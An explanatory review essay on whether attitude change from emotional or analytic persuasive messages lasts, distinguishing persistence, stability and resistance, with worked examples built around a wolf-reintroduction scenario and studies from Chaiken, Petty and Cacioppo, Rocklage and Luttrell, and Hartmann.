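# How long belief change lasts after emotional and analytic persuasion

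## What is being compared, and what it means for persuasion to last

Persuasion is the attempt to change what people think, feel or do through a message, such as a speech, an advertisement, a leaflet or a conversation. Psychologists were already running experiments on emotional and rational appeals in the 1930s. In such experiments, researchers usually give the message to some people and not to others, then compare the two groups' opinions. A separate question is how much of the difference remains a week, a month or a year later. The answer matters to people who run health or election campaigns, and to anyone who wants to know whether a conversation with a language model changed a person's mind or only their answers that afternoon.

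Many people think they know roughly how the answer goes. A mind changed by argument stays changed, and a mind changed by feeling drifts back once the feeling has gone. The psychologists Matthew Rocklage and Andrew Luttrell asked more than 1,000 people about this. Only 15% expressed any belief that attitudes based on emotion would be the more stable kind, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Opinions and Attitudes Can Last When They Are Based on Emotion*. (The other 85% includes anyone who expected no difference, so the number who hold the assumption in its full form must be smaller.)

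An opinion can outlive the emotion that produced it. For example, ten minutes of terror with a dog can leave someone disliking dogs for forty years. Reynolds (2021), in *Opinions based on feelings are surprisingly stable*, describes the assumption that opinions based on emotions are short-lived because emotions are, then reports evidence against it. *Emotion beliefs*, a review of what people believe about emotions, notes that emotions often last much longer or shorter than people expect.

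The assumption is also ambiguous, and this must be resolved before any evidence can count for or against it. "Emotional persuasion" can refer to what is in the message, what the resulting opinion is based on, or how little the audience thought, and these can vary independently.

### Message, basis and thought

An *attitude* is a person's favourable or unfavourable evaluation of something. A *belief* is what a person takes to be true, and researchers often measure it as a probability or a degree of agreement. Suppose a government plans to bring wolves back to a hill district. Opposing the plan is an attitude, while thinking that wolves would kill two hundred sheep a year is a belief, which could turn out to be false. A message can change either one without changing the other, so anyone claiming that "opinion change" lasted has to specify which one the researchers measured.

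Suppose two messages against the plan circulate in the district. One is a letter from a shepherd describing the morning she found eleven of her ewes torn open. It is an *emotional message*, designed to persuade by evoking feeling. The other is a wildlife agency report with figures on livestock losses. It is an *analytic message*, designed to persuade by giving reasons, facts or figures. The difference is in the content of the messages, so a researcher can establish it by reading them before anyone in the district does.

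A persuasive message is distinct from the attitude a reader ends up with. An attitude has an *affective basis* if it rests mainly on feelings about its object and a *cognitive basis* if it rests mainly on beliefs about it. Someone who opposes the plan because he dreads wolves has an attitude with an affective basis, while his neighbour, who opposes it because she expects the small farms to fail, has one with a cognitive basis.

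*Elaboration* is how much a person thinks about the issue-relevant content of a message. The elaboration likelihood model, a prominent theory of persuasion, is named after it. A reader who asks whether the shepherd's losses are typical, and whether fences would have prevented them, is elaborating a great deal, while a reader who notices only the crest on the report's cover is hardly elaborating.

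Two kinds of message, two kinds of basis and two levels of thought make eight combinations, all easy to imagine. The everyday assumption covers only two of them. In one, the reader studies the figures, forms beliefs and keeps them. In the other, the reader feels a pang at the letter, doesn't think about it, and has lost the feeling by the weekend.

| Message | Thought | Basis of the attitude | What the reader does |
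|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional | High | Cognitive | Finds the letter upsetting, works out what such losses would cost a small farm, and concludes that the farms could not survive them |
| Emotional | High | Affective | Goes through the letter detail by detail, asks whether it could happen on his own hill, decides that it could, and comes to dread wolves |
| Emotional | Low | Cognitive | Skims the letter and takes from it a single belief, that wolves ruin farmers, without asking whether one flock shows this |
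| Analytic | High | Affective | Works through the loss figures line by line and feels more horror at wolves the better she understands the scale |
| Analytic | Low | Cognitive | Sees the crest and the columns, supposes that whoever compiled them must know, and accepts the conclusion |
| Analytic | Low | Affective | Catches one large number of dead sheep, recoils, and reads no further |

Two of these rows count especially against the assumption. The reader who finds the letter upsetting and then thinks it through has read an emotional message, but has also done the reasoning that supposedly makes opinions last. The reader who accepts the report because of its crest has read only facts and figures but hasn't reasoned about any of them, so if his opinion fades within a week, that isn't evidence that persuasion by argument is short-lived.

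A message's initial effect also depends on who receives it. *Affective cognitive matching in persuasion* describes experiments in which a message had more effect when its emotional or factual content matched the type of information the recipient tended to process, provided the content was strong. The shepherd's letter may therefore persuade one household and have almost no effect on the neighbors. If an experiment finds the letter more persuasive than the report, the result may not hold for people who didn't take part.

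Even careful researchers blur these distinctions when they write for the public. According to the Association for Psychological Science, Rocklage and Luttrell's question to 1,000 respondents contrasted attitudes based on feelings or emotional reactions with attitudes based on thinking and rational analysis. Feelings are a basis for an attitude, while thinking is something a person does with a message, and two of the readers in the table think hard and end up with a feeling. The wording is reasonable for a survey of popular opinion, because the public draws the line in the same place, but it leaves out too much to describe what could make persuasion last.

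### Persistence, stability and resistance

The word "lasting" is also ambiguous. Psychologists who call an attitude durable may mean any of several things, and evidence for one is regularly presented as evidence for another.

*Persistence* is the extent to which a change caused by a message lasts. *Stability* is how little a person's attitude changes between two measurements, whatever produced the attitude. *Resistance* is how well an attitude withstands a later opposing message.

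Stability is the easiest to observe, since it only requires asking the same people the same question twice. Erber, Hodges and Wilson, in a chapter on attitude strength and stability, cite a study by Marwell, Aiken and Demerath which found that the political attitudes of civil rights workers changed little in 20 years. But this doesn't show whether persuasion lasts, because the study does not isolate a message whose effect could have lasted or faded. The workers may have got their convictions from their parents, from friends, from a speech or from what they saw around them, and the stability would look the same in each case.

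Much of the best-known evidence on emotion and lasting opinion is of this type. In *Attitudes Based on Feelings*, Rocklage and Luttrell (2021) report seven longitudinal studies with more than 20,000 people. They generally found that the more emotional an opinion was, the less it changed over time, particularly if it was positive. In one study, participants chose adjectives to describe their Christmas gifts the day after Christmas. "Worthwhile" indicated a practical reaction and "delightful" an emotional one. When participants evaluated the gifts again a month later, opinions that had begun with a stronger positive emotional reaction had changed less. This is good evidence about how the basis of an attitude relates to its stability. But nobody in the study was trying to persuade the participants, so it doesn't show that an emotional message has a lasting effect.

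The last of the seven studies comes closer to measuring persistence. Participants read either encyclopedic facts about an aquatic animal the researchers had made up or an account of a swimmer's encounter with it, and the attitudes of those who read about the swimmer changed less afterwards. Since nobody could have had a view of the animal beforehand, the attitudes must have come largely from the texts. Stability is therefore a much better stand-in for persistence here than it was with the gifts. It is a poorer one for wolves, taxes or vaccines, because people already have opinions about these and keep seeing news that gives them reasons to change their minds.

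A hypothetical example shows how much the two can differ. Suppose a control group, which receives no message, scores 50 on a 100-point scale of support for some policy, and a group that has just read a message scores 60. The message's effect is 10 points.

Suppose that a month later the readers are still at 60, with no individual change, but the control group has risen to 60 on its own. The readers' attitudes are stable, but the message no longer has an effect, since people who never saw it now think the same. Or suppose instead that a scandal lowers everyone by 15 points, the readers to 45 and the control group to 35. Everyone's attitude has changed, but the message still makes a difference of 10 points, as it did on the first day. Anyone who followed only the readers would wrongly conclude that the effect lasted in the first case and disappeared in the second.

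Measuring resistance takes a different experiment, in which the researchers come back with an argument for the other side. The reader who trusted the crest may go on opposing wolves for a year because nobody brings the subject up, then drop his opposition when he first hears a rival expert. His change of mind persisted but had very little resistance. The reverse also happens. Someone may have an answer to every objection in the week after reading the report, but by the following winter have forgotten the figures and become indifferent again.

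Luttrell and Togans (2021), in *The Stability of Moralized Attitudes Over Time*, treat resistance and stability as separate for the same reason. Earlier research had shown that attitudes people see as moral tend to hold up under direct challenge, but whether they also stay stable when nobody challenges them was an open question. Five longitudinal studies covering 19 topics supported the idea that they do. Resistance and stability often go together, but evidence of one is not enough to infer the other.

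### How much of an effect remains

Persistence, then, is about a difference between groups, and to measure it researchers have to take that difference at least twice. They assign people at random to receive the message or not, so that nothing but the message and chance separates the groups at the start. The *immediate effect* is the treated group's mean minus the control group's mean just after the message. The *remaining effect* is the same subtraction after a delay, with new measurements of both groups. The *retained share* puts one over the other:

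**retained share = remaining effect / immediate effect**

Suppose a control group scores 50 throughout. People who receive message A score 62 immediately afterwards and 53 a month later, while people who receive message B score 56 and then 53.

| | Immediate effect | Remaining effect | Points lost | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message A | 12 | 3 | 9 | 25% |
| Message B | 6 | 3 | 3 | 50% |

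Which message lasted better depends on the measure. After a month, B had kept half of its effect and A only a quarter, and A had lost three times as many points. But the two audiences were then in the same place, 3 points from where they would have been without any message.

The right figure depends on the question. The retained share measures how well a change held up, given that it happened, so it suits someone with a theory about what makes attitudes durable. The remaining effect measures how much difference the message still makes to opinion, so it is the right measure for a campaign manager or someone worried about manipulation. The points lost show how much a measurement on the day of the message would have overstated the effect a month later.

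If A is the shepherd's letter and B is the agency's report, the emotional message faded more but had just as large an effect in the end. Two people can therefore agree on all the numbers and still disagree about whether emotional persuasion lasts. A third message that moves opinion by 20 points and keeps 4 has a retained share of only 20%, the lowest of the three, but leaves the largest effect.

The retained share also can't be interpreted without knowing when it was measured. A share of 50% after a week can't be compared with 25% after a year without knowing the shape of the decay in between. The share is unstable when the immediate effect is small. If that effect is two points, a one-point measurement error can cut the share by a third or double it, and if there is no immediate effect, the share is undefined. It can exceed 100% if the effect grows during the delay, and it is negative if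 the effect reverses, leaving the treated group on the other side of the control group.

The retained share also describes groups. A retained share of 25% would result if every reader of the letter kept a quarter of their attitude change. It would also result if the letter moved every reader equally, and a quarter of them kept the whole change while the rest returned to their original attitudes. The group means would be identical in both cases, even though individual readers' attitudes changed very differently.

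## How thinking about arguments can make attitude change last

The elaboration likelihood model began as an attempt to explain why some attitude changes last longer than others. In *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, Richard Petty and John Cacioppo (1986) recall reviewing the research on this question and finding that the existing explanations seemed to fall into two groups. In one, people thought carefully about the merits of a proposal. In the other, a simple feature of the situation, such as an attractive speaker, changed people's attitudes without much thought. Changes that came from careful thought appeared to last longer.

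Petty and Cacioppo's claim is about how much people think about a message, so it doesn't imply that the effects of argument last while those of emotion fade. People can think hard about a shepherd's grief or hardly at all about a table of figures.

### Two routes to a changed attitude

In the model, people elaborate on a persuasive message only if they have both the motivation and the ability. They are more motivated when the topic affects them personally, when they are responsible for a decision, or when they have a high *need for cognition*, which roughly means that they enjoy thinking. Their ability depends on things like distraction, background knowledge, how clear the message is and how often they hear it. A sheep farmer may care a great deal about the wolf agency's report but be unable to follow its statistics.

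A person who is motivated and able to think about a message compares its arguments with what they already know and forms their own thoughts about them. These thoughts may be favourable or unfavourable, so paying close attention to a weak argument can leave someone less persuaded than glancing at it would. If the thoughts are mostly favourable, and the person adopts them and stores them in memory, the attitude has changed by the *central route*.

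If one of these conditions fails, people keep the attitude they had unless a *peripheral cue* shifts it. A peripheral cue is anything that can change an attitude without the person examining the arguments, such as an expert's name or the sheer number of arguments. Persuasion through such cues is called the *peripheral route*.

The two routes are the ends of a continuum, and much persuasion falls between them. As people examine arguments less, cues have more influence.

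People who take the central route judge the arguments themselves, but they can still be biased. Parents deciding whether their son is a delinquent may think about the evidence for hours and interpret all of it to favor one conclusion. Mental effort alone also doesn't make thinking central. A listener might work out that a speaker is arguing against his own interests, infer that he must be honest, and accept his conclusion. Petty and Cacioppo count this as peripheral because she reasoned about the speaker and never judged his arguments.

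According to the last of the model's seven postulates, attitude changes that result mostly from processing arguments should last longer, resist opposing messages better and predict behaviour better than changes that result mostly from cues. Petty and Cacioppo (1986) devote a separate chapter, *Consequences of the Route to Persuasion*, to the evidence for this.

### Why thought might preserve an attitude

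Petty and Cacioppo give several reasons why thinking about arguments makes attitude change last. A reader who evaluates the wolf report has to recall what she thinks and knows about wolves with each new argument. She compares the losses it describes with her own, remembers what a neighbour said about fences, and revises her view a little each time. This ties the attitude to other knowledge and makes it easier to bring to mind. A reader who relies on the agency's crest may think of his opinion of wolves only once, when he updates it. He may think mostly about whether agencies are trustworthy, which doesn't connect his new attitude to anything he knows about wolves.

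When someone asks the careful reader about wolves a month later, she may remember her reasons and reach the same conclusion from them again. Or she may recall the attitude itself, which can last even if she has forgotten every figure. Petty and Cacioppo also suggest that people who know they have thought about an issue feel more confident in their opinion, and so are slower to give it up.

The postulate compares only people who received the same message and changed *to the same degree*, some by the central route and others by the peripheral one. It is therefore about the share of that change they keep, not the size of the effect that remains.

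They also accept that peripheral change can last if people encounter the message and the cue often enough. Otherwise they expect it to be short-lived, so a campaign that relies on a cue has to keep reminding its audience of that cue, for instance with posters and repeated advertising.

### Rules of thumb, and a theory with one route

Chaiken (1980) developed a similar theory in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*. In *systematic processing*, people work through the arguments and judge whether they support the conclusion. In *heuristic processing*, they apply a simple rule learned from experience, such as "people generally agree with people they like." These rules save effort but can lead to more mistakes, so the theory predicts that people will rely on them when little is at stake. In later versions of this heuristic-systematic model, people put in only as much effort as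 they need to feel sufficiently confident.

A heuristic is a rule, which makes it a narrower concept than a peripheral cue. Pleasant music in an advertisement can make someone like a product without their applying any rule, but Petty and Cacioppo would still call the music a cue. Chaiken's explanation of persistence is simpler than theirs. She assumed that opinions last when people have thoughts to support them, and that people have more of these thoughts when they agreed because of what the speaker said rather than who the speaker was.

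Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) reject the division into two kinds of processing. In their *unimodel*, people always draw conclusions from evidence in the same way. "The agency supports this, and agencies are usually right" has the same form as "Wolves kill sheep, and whatever kills sheep hurts farmers." On this account, people seem to process speakers' credentials differently from arguments because experimenters have usually presented the credentials in a line or two and then given the arguments at length. If the credentials were long and complicated, people would need motivation and ability to use them too.

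The unimodel gives no reason to expect attitude change based on an argument to last longer than change based on a source's credentials just because it came from an argument. How long the change lasts would have to depend on how much the person thought about the evidence and how easily they can recall it. So although the three theories disagree about how many processes persuasion involves, none of them ties lasting change to factual content itself.

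### Emotion is not simply a peripheral cue

Popular summaries, however, often give the impression that emotional persuasion fades. Simply Psychology's *Elaboration Likelihood Model*, for example, lists emotional pull and mood among the common peripheral cues and describes attitude change through the peripheral route as short-lived. This impression has some basis, since Petty and Cacioppo's own diagram lists positive and negative affect as cues.

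But the diagram only gives examples. Under the model's third postulate, the same variable can serve as an argument, act as a cue, or affect how much people think and in which direction. In later versions of the model, a variable's role depends on the level of elaboration. The shepherd's letter could play any of these roles.

When elaboration is low, emotion can work as a cue. A man leafing through the local paper reads a line about the torn ewes, feels disgust, and turns the page with a slightly worse opinion of wolves. The everyday assumption fits this case, and the model predicts that his change of attitude will be fragile.

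When elaboration is high, people can treat a feeling as an argument. A mother deciding whether she would still let her children play on the hill may consider her own dread relevant, because she would have to live with it if the plan went ahead. Petty and Cacioppo say that people can scrutinise feelings as well as beliefs if they see them as central to the merits of the issue. To illustrate how much depends on the audience, they imagine a cigarette advertisement that shows a couple riding through mountains above a list of twenty reasons to buy the brand. For teenage smokers who care about their image, the rugged scenery is the relevant information and could have a lasting effect on their attitudes. Teenage nonsmokers may treat the twenty reasons as a mere cue, noticing only that there are a lot of them.

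Emotion can also bias thinking at high elaboration. An angry reader of the letter might think of many ways wolves do harm and never consider guard dogs. Her lopsided attitude could still last for years, because the postulate is about how much thought went into an attitude, even if that thought was biased. Likewise, *Ambivalent Stereotypes and Persuasion* describes speaker traits such as likability and expertise as the basis of simple rules for people who put in little effort, and as possible sources of bias for people who think hard.

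Finally, emotion can change how much people think, most likely when other factors haven't already determined this. A mildly interested resident who is alarmed by the letter may read the whole agency report, while a cheerful one might decide that there's no problem worth thinking about.

The model therefore does not predict that the effects of emotional messages generally fade faster than those of analytic ones. To predict which will last longer, a researcher has to find out how much a particular audience thought about the message and what part emotion played in that thinking.

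Because the model allows emotion to do four different things, researchers can make it fit nearly any result after the fact. They can say that an emotional message served as a cue if its effect vanished, or as an argument if its effect lasted. This explanation is informative only if researchers establish how much people were thinking by some means other than how long the effect lasted, such as manipulating involvement or checking whether strong arguments persuaded people more than weak ones.

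### Experiments that measured attitudes again

Chaiken varied how involved students were in a topic and then measured their opinions twice. Students at the University of Massachusetts read an interview in which a university administrator argued either that people should sleep much less than eight hours a night or that the university should adopt a trimester system. He gave either two arguments or six. Earlier in the interview, he had either praised undergraduates as responsible and mature or complained that they were neither. All the students expected to return for an interview and a group discussion, but only those in the high-involvement group expected to discuss the topic they were reading about.

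About ten days later, an experimenter telephoned the students, pretending to run a campus opinion survey. Chaiken recruited 207 students and analysed 183. Students who had read about sleep were the control group for the trimester topic, and vice versa, so her scores are differences between groups, in points on a 15-point scale.

| Involvement | Administrator | Immediate effect | Remaining effect | Retained share |
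|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Likable | 2.48 | 2.78 | 112% |
| High | Unlikable | 1.88 | 1.54 | 82% |
| Low | Likable | 2.59 | 1.65 | 64% |
| Low | Unlikable | 1.18 | 1.00 | 85% |

The only statistically significant decline was among uninvolved students who heard the likable administrator. Both dual-process theories would predict this, because these students had little reason to think about the arguments and a pleasant speaker to agree with. The immediate effects were nearly equal in the two likable-administrator groups, so comparing them is close to the test Petty and Cacioppo call for. With the unlikable administrator, involvement made almost no difference to the share of attitude change retained, though the uninvolved students had barely changed their attitudes in the first place and so had little change to reverse.

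The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. If Chaiken's account is right, involved students should respond more to the number of arguments, and less to likability, than uninvolved students do. The immediate results were in that direction, but neither interaction was significant (p = .24 and .25). In the finer breakdown, involved students who read six arguments from the unlikable administrator went from 3.28 to 2.15, a larger loss than in any row of the table. Their change should have lasted, because it came from six arguments and in spite of the speaker. But each of these smaller groups had only 20 to 26 students, so the result could easily be chance.

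A more serious problem with the design is that the involved students were still expecting their discussion when the telephone rang. They had read for longer in the laboratory and recalled more arguments (2.40 on average, against 1.98), so they probably thought more at the time. But they also had ten days to prepare for the discussion, and the experiment cannot separate the thinking they did while reading from any they did afterwards.

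The same question applies to the longest follow-ups in this literature. In *Discovery of Reliable Attitude Change Persistence Resulting from a Transmitter Tuning Set*, Boninger and colleagues (1990) led some people to expect, before they read a persuasive message, that they would pass its contents on to others. The rest expected to receive more information or had no such instructions. In four studies, with 208 students and 300 other adults, the people who expected to pass the message on consistently kept more of their attitude change after two to five months. People who expect to explain a message may organise it better as they read, rehearse it afterwards, or actually tell their friends about it, and any of these could help the attitude change last.

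In 1992, Haugtvedt and Petty compared people with a high and a low need for cognition, which is how much someone enjoys thinking. Both groups liked a product about equally after seeing an advertisement for it, but the attitudes of those who enjoy thinking faded less over a short delay. In a companion experiment, their new beliefs also resisted an opposing message better. The groups' similar initial attitudes strengthen the comparison, but researchers can't assign personality at random, and people who enjoy thinking may also differ from others in memory or knowledge.

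Attitudes based on cues don't always fade. Sengupta and colleagues found in 1997 that people who had paid little attention to an advertisement kept their attitudes better when its cue was related to the type of product than when it was unrelated. A plausible reason is that people remember a related cue whenever they think of the product. If so, part of the usual advantage of arguments may be that they are about the topic, while a cue such as the speaker's smile is not.

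### How long the influence of a credible source lasts

Kumkale, Albarracín and Seignourel (2010), in *The Effects of Source Credibility*, pooled experiments in which some people received a message from a credible source and others from a source without credibility. They included only experiments that measured attitudes at least twice after the message, which makes this one of the few meta-analyses that bear directly on persistence. After they dropped one outlier they had 53 data sets with 4,502 participants. (Chaiken's experiment is not among them, because her article lacked the necessary statistics.)

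Source credibility is a classic peripheral cue. Just after the message, the credible source had an advantage of 0.35 standard deviations. At the second measurement, about two weeks later on average, the advantage had fallen to 0.21, or 60% of its initial size.

How steeply it declined depended on what else people had to go on:

| Audience | Immediate advantage | Later advantage | Retained share |
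|---|---|---|---|
| No prior attitude, low or moderate knowledge | 0.75 | 0.35 | 47% |
| No prior attitude, high knowledge | 0.46 | 0.29 | 63% |
| Prior attitude, low or moderate knowledge | 0.33 | 0.19 | 58% |
| Prior attitude, high knowledge | 0.24 | 0.16 | 67% |

People with no opinion and little knowledge relied most on the source, and its influence on them faded by the largest proportion. Kumkale and colleagues interpret this as a sign that these people had used credibility as a rule of thumb. The figures fit that interpretation, but the source still had its largest effect on this group two weeks later. A campaign manager who chose an audience only by the share of influence retained would therefore send a trusted spokesman to people he influences less.

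Repetition also helped the source's advantage last. Among people without a prior attitude, it fell from 0.78 to 0.27 if they met the message once, but only from 0.53 to 0.37 if they met it repeatedly. The most striking case is a 1971 experiment by Johnson and Watkins, one of two that Petty and Cacioppo cite for the idea that repetition can make peripheral change durable. After a single exposure, the advantage fell from 1.62 to 0.39 in four weeks. When the message was repeated five times, it fell only from 1.38 to 1.29. The exact values are unreliable because each group had only 19 people. Still, the speaker's credibility mattered almost as much at the end as at the start, which suggests that repetition had not led listeners to replace their trust in him with a judgment of the arguments, although Kumkale and colleagues treat it as an opportunity to think about the content.

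For comparison, the meta-analysis also included 16 groups that received a message with no information about its source. Their attitudes barely changed between the two measurements (−0.07, with a confidence interval from −0.17 to 0.03). Kumkale and colleagues conclude that persuasion lasted when it came from the message's content but not when it came from the source.

The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the source's influence is the difference between two groups, while the other figure is the change within one group. The difference can shrink because people who trusted the speaker become less persuaded, or because people who distrusted him become more persuaded, a delayed rise that psychologists call the sleeper effect. A smaller difference therefore doesn't always mean that persuasion has faded. The experiments also rarely varied the strength of the arguments, so most of them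 didn't directly test how closely people had examined those arguments.

Albarracín and Kumkale (2016) later reported that weak messages from credible sources became more persuasive over time, which contradicts the simple version of the postulate. They attribute this to people attending to the source rather than the arguments, then reconstructing their attitudes later. On that account, paying little attention to the arguments helped the message because people had not noticed how weak the arguments were.

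### Strong arguments, weak arguments and a failed replication

Much of the evidence for the elaboration likelihood model is about how argument strength affects persuasion, not how long persuasion lasts. In the standard experiment, people receive either a strong or a weak version of the same case. The strong version should persuade them much more than the weak one if they are thinking about the arguments, but only slightly more if they aren't. Carpenter's 2015 meta-analysis supports this prediction. But the prediction would hold even if every effect disappeared by the next morning, so the meta-analysis gives no independent support to the claim that change produced by thinking about arguments lasts.

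Many Labs 3, a project in which many laboratories repeated well-known psychology experiments, failed to reproduce the finding that argument quality matters more to people with a high need for cognition. Luttrell, Petty and Xu argued that the project's procedure had departed from the conditions under which the model predicts the effect. They tested that procedure alongside one they considered more suitable, and found the effect only with the second. Their test makes this explanation more convincing than an untested one, but an effect that depends on such details is less useful to anyone applying the model outside the laboratory.

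Both sides of this dispute measured attitudes soon after the message, so it bears on persistence only indirectly, through Haugtvedt and Petty's experiments. These used need for cognition as a proxy for how much people thought. If need for cognition doesn't reliably predict how closely people examine arguments, there is less reason to attribute the persistence in these experiments to thought.

The experiments on persistence varied how much people thought, how much reason they had to think, or who was speaking, but they did not compare emotional content with analytic content. A partial exception is a set of experiments that McCroskey conducted in 1966 on capital punishment and federal control of education, which are included in the meta-analysis by Kumkale and colleagues. Some versions of the messages contained evidence and others did not. Four to seven weeks later, the credible source's advantage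 averaged about 0.04 standard deviations for messages with evidence and 0.30 for messages without it. Evidence may have made the speaker's credibility matter less, although one of the four comparisons went slightly the other way. But these figures are differences between speakers, so they don't show which messages had the more lasting effect, and leaving evidence out of a speech doesn't make it emotional. To test the everyday assumption, researchers would have to give one group the shepherd's letter and another the agency's report, make sure that both groups thought about them equally hard, and measure their attitudes a month later.

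## How feeling can make attitude change last

Someone horrified by the shepherd's letter will probably have calmed down by bedtime. If her new opposition to wolves depends only on being upset, it should weaken as the feeling fades. But if the letter has taught her to associate wolves with horror, the feeling can return whenever she thinks of them. Her opinion could then last for years, even though she rarely feels horrified.

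### From a passing feeling to a lasting association

An emotional state is temporary, and it may have nothing to do with what a person is judging. A man who has just quarrelled with his brother might rate wolves at 35 on a 100-point scale instead of his usual 45. The next day he will be back at 45, because his anger was never about wolves. The everyday assumption holds for him, but it need not hold for someone whose attitude has an affective basis, since her feelings are about wolves and she can have them again in any mood.

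Rocklage and Fazio, in *Attitude accessibility as a function of emotionality*, discuss why such an attitude might be especially strong. People easily notice an emotional reaction and can clearly tell from it whether they like something, so they may form a stronger association in memory between the thing and their evaluation of it. Psychologists call an attitude that comes to mind easily *accessible*, and often measure accessibility by timing how quickly people can report whether they like something. An accessible attitude might last because people can recall it, and so have less need to work out their opinion again from whatever they are thinking about that day.

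To test the link with accessibility, researchers need to measure how emotional an attitude is separately from how extreme it is. Rocklage and Fazio do this with a list of adjectives that a large group of judges rated in advance. "Delightful" and "smart" are almost equally positive, at 3.32 and 3.34 on a scale that ends at 4.50, but the judges rated "delightful" 7.27 out of 9 for emotion and "smart" only 2.89. So if one driver calls a car delightful and another calls it smart, they probably like it about equally, but the first driver's liking rests more on feeling. Participants only have to pick the word that fits, not work out how much of their opinion comes from feelings and how much from beliefs.

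In three experiments, 182 students chose adjectives for more than 40 things, such as roller coasters, traffic lights and power plants. They then pressed a key as fast as they could to show whether they were for or against each one. The more emotional the adjective they had chosen, the faster they responded, even after Rocklage and Fazio controlled for how extreme the attitude was. A fourth experiment, with 97 people recruited online, put the timed task first, in case choosing adjectives had made some attitudes easier to recall, and the result was the same. The differences were small (less than a fifth of a second on responses that took about a second) and statistically reliable only for positive attitudes.

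An earlier study by Giner-Sorolla found that emotional attitudes were more accessible only if they were also extreme. Rocklage and Fazio found no sign of that restriction. They point out that participants in the earlier study had to set aside their feelings and rate only their beliefs, which is hard to do, and that the method left 36% of the attitudes out of the analysis.

None of these experiments included a follow-up. They support the idea that emotion makes attitudes more accessible, but they don't show that accessible attitudes last.

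Researchers also disagree about whether people store attitudes at all. Schwarz (2007), in *Attitude construction*, discusses models in which people form a new judgment each time someone asks them. On this view, an opinion looks stable when similar considerations come to mind each time. Emotion could still produce stability, because a woman who feels dread every time she thinks of wolves will keep reaching the same judgment. But the two accounts suggest different results when circumstances change, for example if an interviewer first shows her a photograph of wolf cubs. If she has a strong stored attitude, she should give much the same answer as before, whereas a judgment formed on the spot could be quite different.

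### Gifts, brands and restaurants

Rocklage and Luttrell used the same kind of adjective measure in *Attitudes Based on Feelings*. In the Christmas study, people described three gifts, which ranged from electric toothbrushes to Star Wars figurines. According to Reynolds, more emotional opinions of the gifts changed less, and so did more extreme ones. In another part of the research, more emotional opinions of 40 brands also changed less.

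The largest data set came from outside the laboratory. Rocklage and Luttrell collected twelve years of Chicago restaurant reviews and kept the about 75,000 written by people who had reviewed the same restaurant more than once. They measured the emotion in the words of each person's first review and compared its star rating with later ones. If the first review was emotional and positive, the rating tended to change less, even when the second review came years later. Negative emotion didn't predict stability, and very negative first reviews were followed by more change than mildly negative ones.

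The reviews are poor evidence about negative attitudes, though, because they leave out many of the most stable ones. Someone who hated a restaurant and went on hating it would usually not go back, and so would not write a second review. The people who did go back after a terrible meal may have had some reason to expect a better one.

Emotion might also add less to negative attitudes because they are consistent even without it. In earlier research, Rocklage and Fazio found that people's negative opinions matched their later snap decisions about equally well whether or not the opinions were emotional, while positive opinions matched better if they were emotional. They measured consistency between two tasks rather than over months, but their result suggests that the lack of an effect for negative emotion doesn't mean dislike based on feeling fades quickly.

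Most of the evidence that emotion stabilises attitudes concerns positive emotion. But the shepherd's letter relies on horror, and many health and political campaigns rely on fear, guilt or anger. Togans and McConnell (2024), who studied nostalgia, note that there is relatively little research on how particular emotions affect attitude strength. Attitude change produced by negative emotion may not last as long as change produced by positive emotion.

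### An experiment with an invented animal

Studies of attitudes toward gifts, brands and restaurants can only show that emotional attitudes tend to be stable. Perhaps people become emotional about things they already know well or use every day, and the familiarity keeps their opinions steady. To find out whether emotion itself makes attitudes last, researchers have to create the emotion themselves.

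In their last study, Rocklage and Luttrell had one group read about a diver's touching encounter with an invented animal, the lemphur, while another group read encyclopedic facts about it. Both groups picked adjectives to describe their attitude right after reading and again over the next few days. The people who had read about the diver described the animal in more emotional terms and had more extreme attitudes at the start, and their attitudes changed less afterwards.

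This is close to the experiment that the everyday assumption calls for, and its result goes against the assumption on two measures at once. Because the animal was new to everyone, a neutral score can roughly stand in for a control group. Suppose that the readers of the encounter started 30 points above neutral and fell to 27, while the readers of the facts started at 20 and fell to 15. These numbers are invented, but they have the pattern that Reynolds describes:

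| Text | Immediate effect | Remaining effect | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encounter | 30 | 27 | 90% |
| Facts | 20 | 15 | 75% |

A group that starts further from neutral than another and drifts back by fewer points has both a larger remaining effect and a larger share of its initial effect left. It therefore does better on both measures, whereas the shepherd's letter can look better on one and worse on the other.

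The difference at the start also makes the result harder to explain, because extremity itself might make attitudes last, whatever they are based on. *Attitudes Based on Feelings* reports that the effects of emotion held "above and beyond other attitude-strength attributes", and Rocklage and Luttrell could use the adjective ratings to separate emotion from extremity. This makes extremity a less likely explanation. But statistical control is only as good as the measures used, and the comparison would have been cleaner if the two texts had produced equally extreme attitudes from the start.

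The texts also differed in more than emotion. One told a story about a person and the other listed facts, and a story may be easier to remember even if it isn't moving. Readers may also have thought more about the diver than about the animal's diet and habitat. If so, the elaboration likelihood model could explain the result without assuming that emotion directly preserves attitudes. A better test would use two stories about the diver, one moving and one dull, and check that people thought equally hard about both.

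It is unclear how far this result extends. The follow-ups came within days, when even a weak attitude might still be intact. The lemphur is also fictional, so people who had read about it would not meet neighbours who disagreed, see news of attacks on sheep or hear politicians promise to protect it. Their attitudes could change only if they forgot or lost interest.

Rocklage told the Association for Psychological Science that researchers already knew careful, rational thought can produce attitudes that change less, and that the new finding is that emotional reactions can do so too. The experiment is good evidence that attitudes based on feeling don't have to fade faster, but weaker evidence that emotional messages generally outlast analytic ones.

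### Leaflets and films in the 1930s

Psychologists had compared emotional and rational messages long before, on a topic that people already had opinions about. In 1935 George Hartmann distributed two leaflets for the Socialist Party in different wards of Allentown, Pennsylvania, before an election that the party had no chance of winning. The rational one was a questionnaire that invited people who wanted a more equal society to vote in line with their views. The emotional one was a letter, supposedly written by the town's young people, that described a father on short hours and a mother trying to make last year's clothes look respectable. The letter won the party more votes (Science News, *Emotional Appeal to Voters Garnered Most Ballots*, 1936).

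Votes matter more than ratings of an imaginary animal, but an election happens once, so the vote count can't measure how much of either leaflet's effect was left by the next spring. That would matter a great deal to a party that wanted to build lasting support for an unpopular programme, though it may not matter to one whose leaflet only has to work until polling day.

In his later essay *Propaganda*, Hartmann recommended polling people before a campaign and again a few weeks or months after it. His example was a 1941 campaign for American naval convoys, in which support might rise from 30% to 50% given effective appeals and "the support of cooperating world events". But his method has no control group, so it cannot separate the campaign's effect from the war's.

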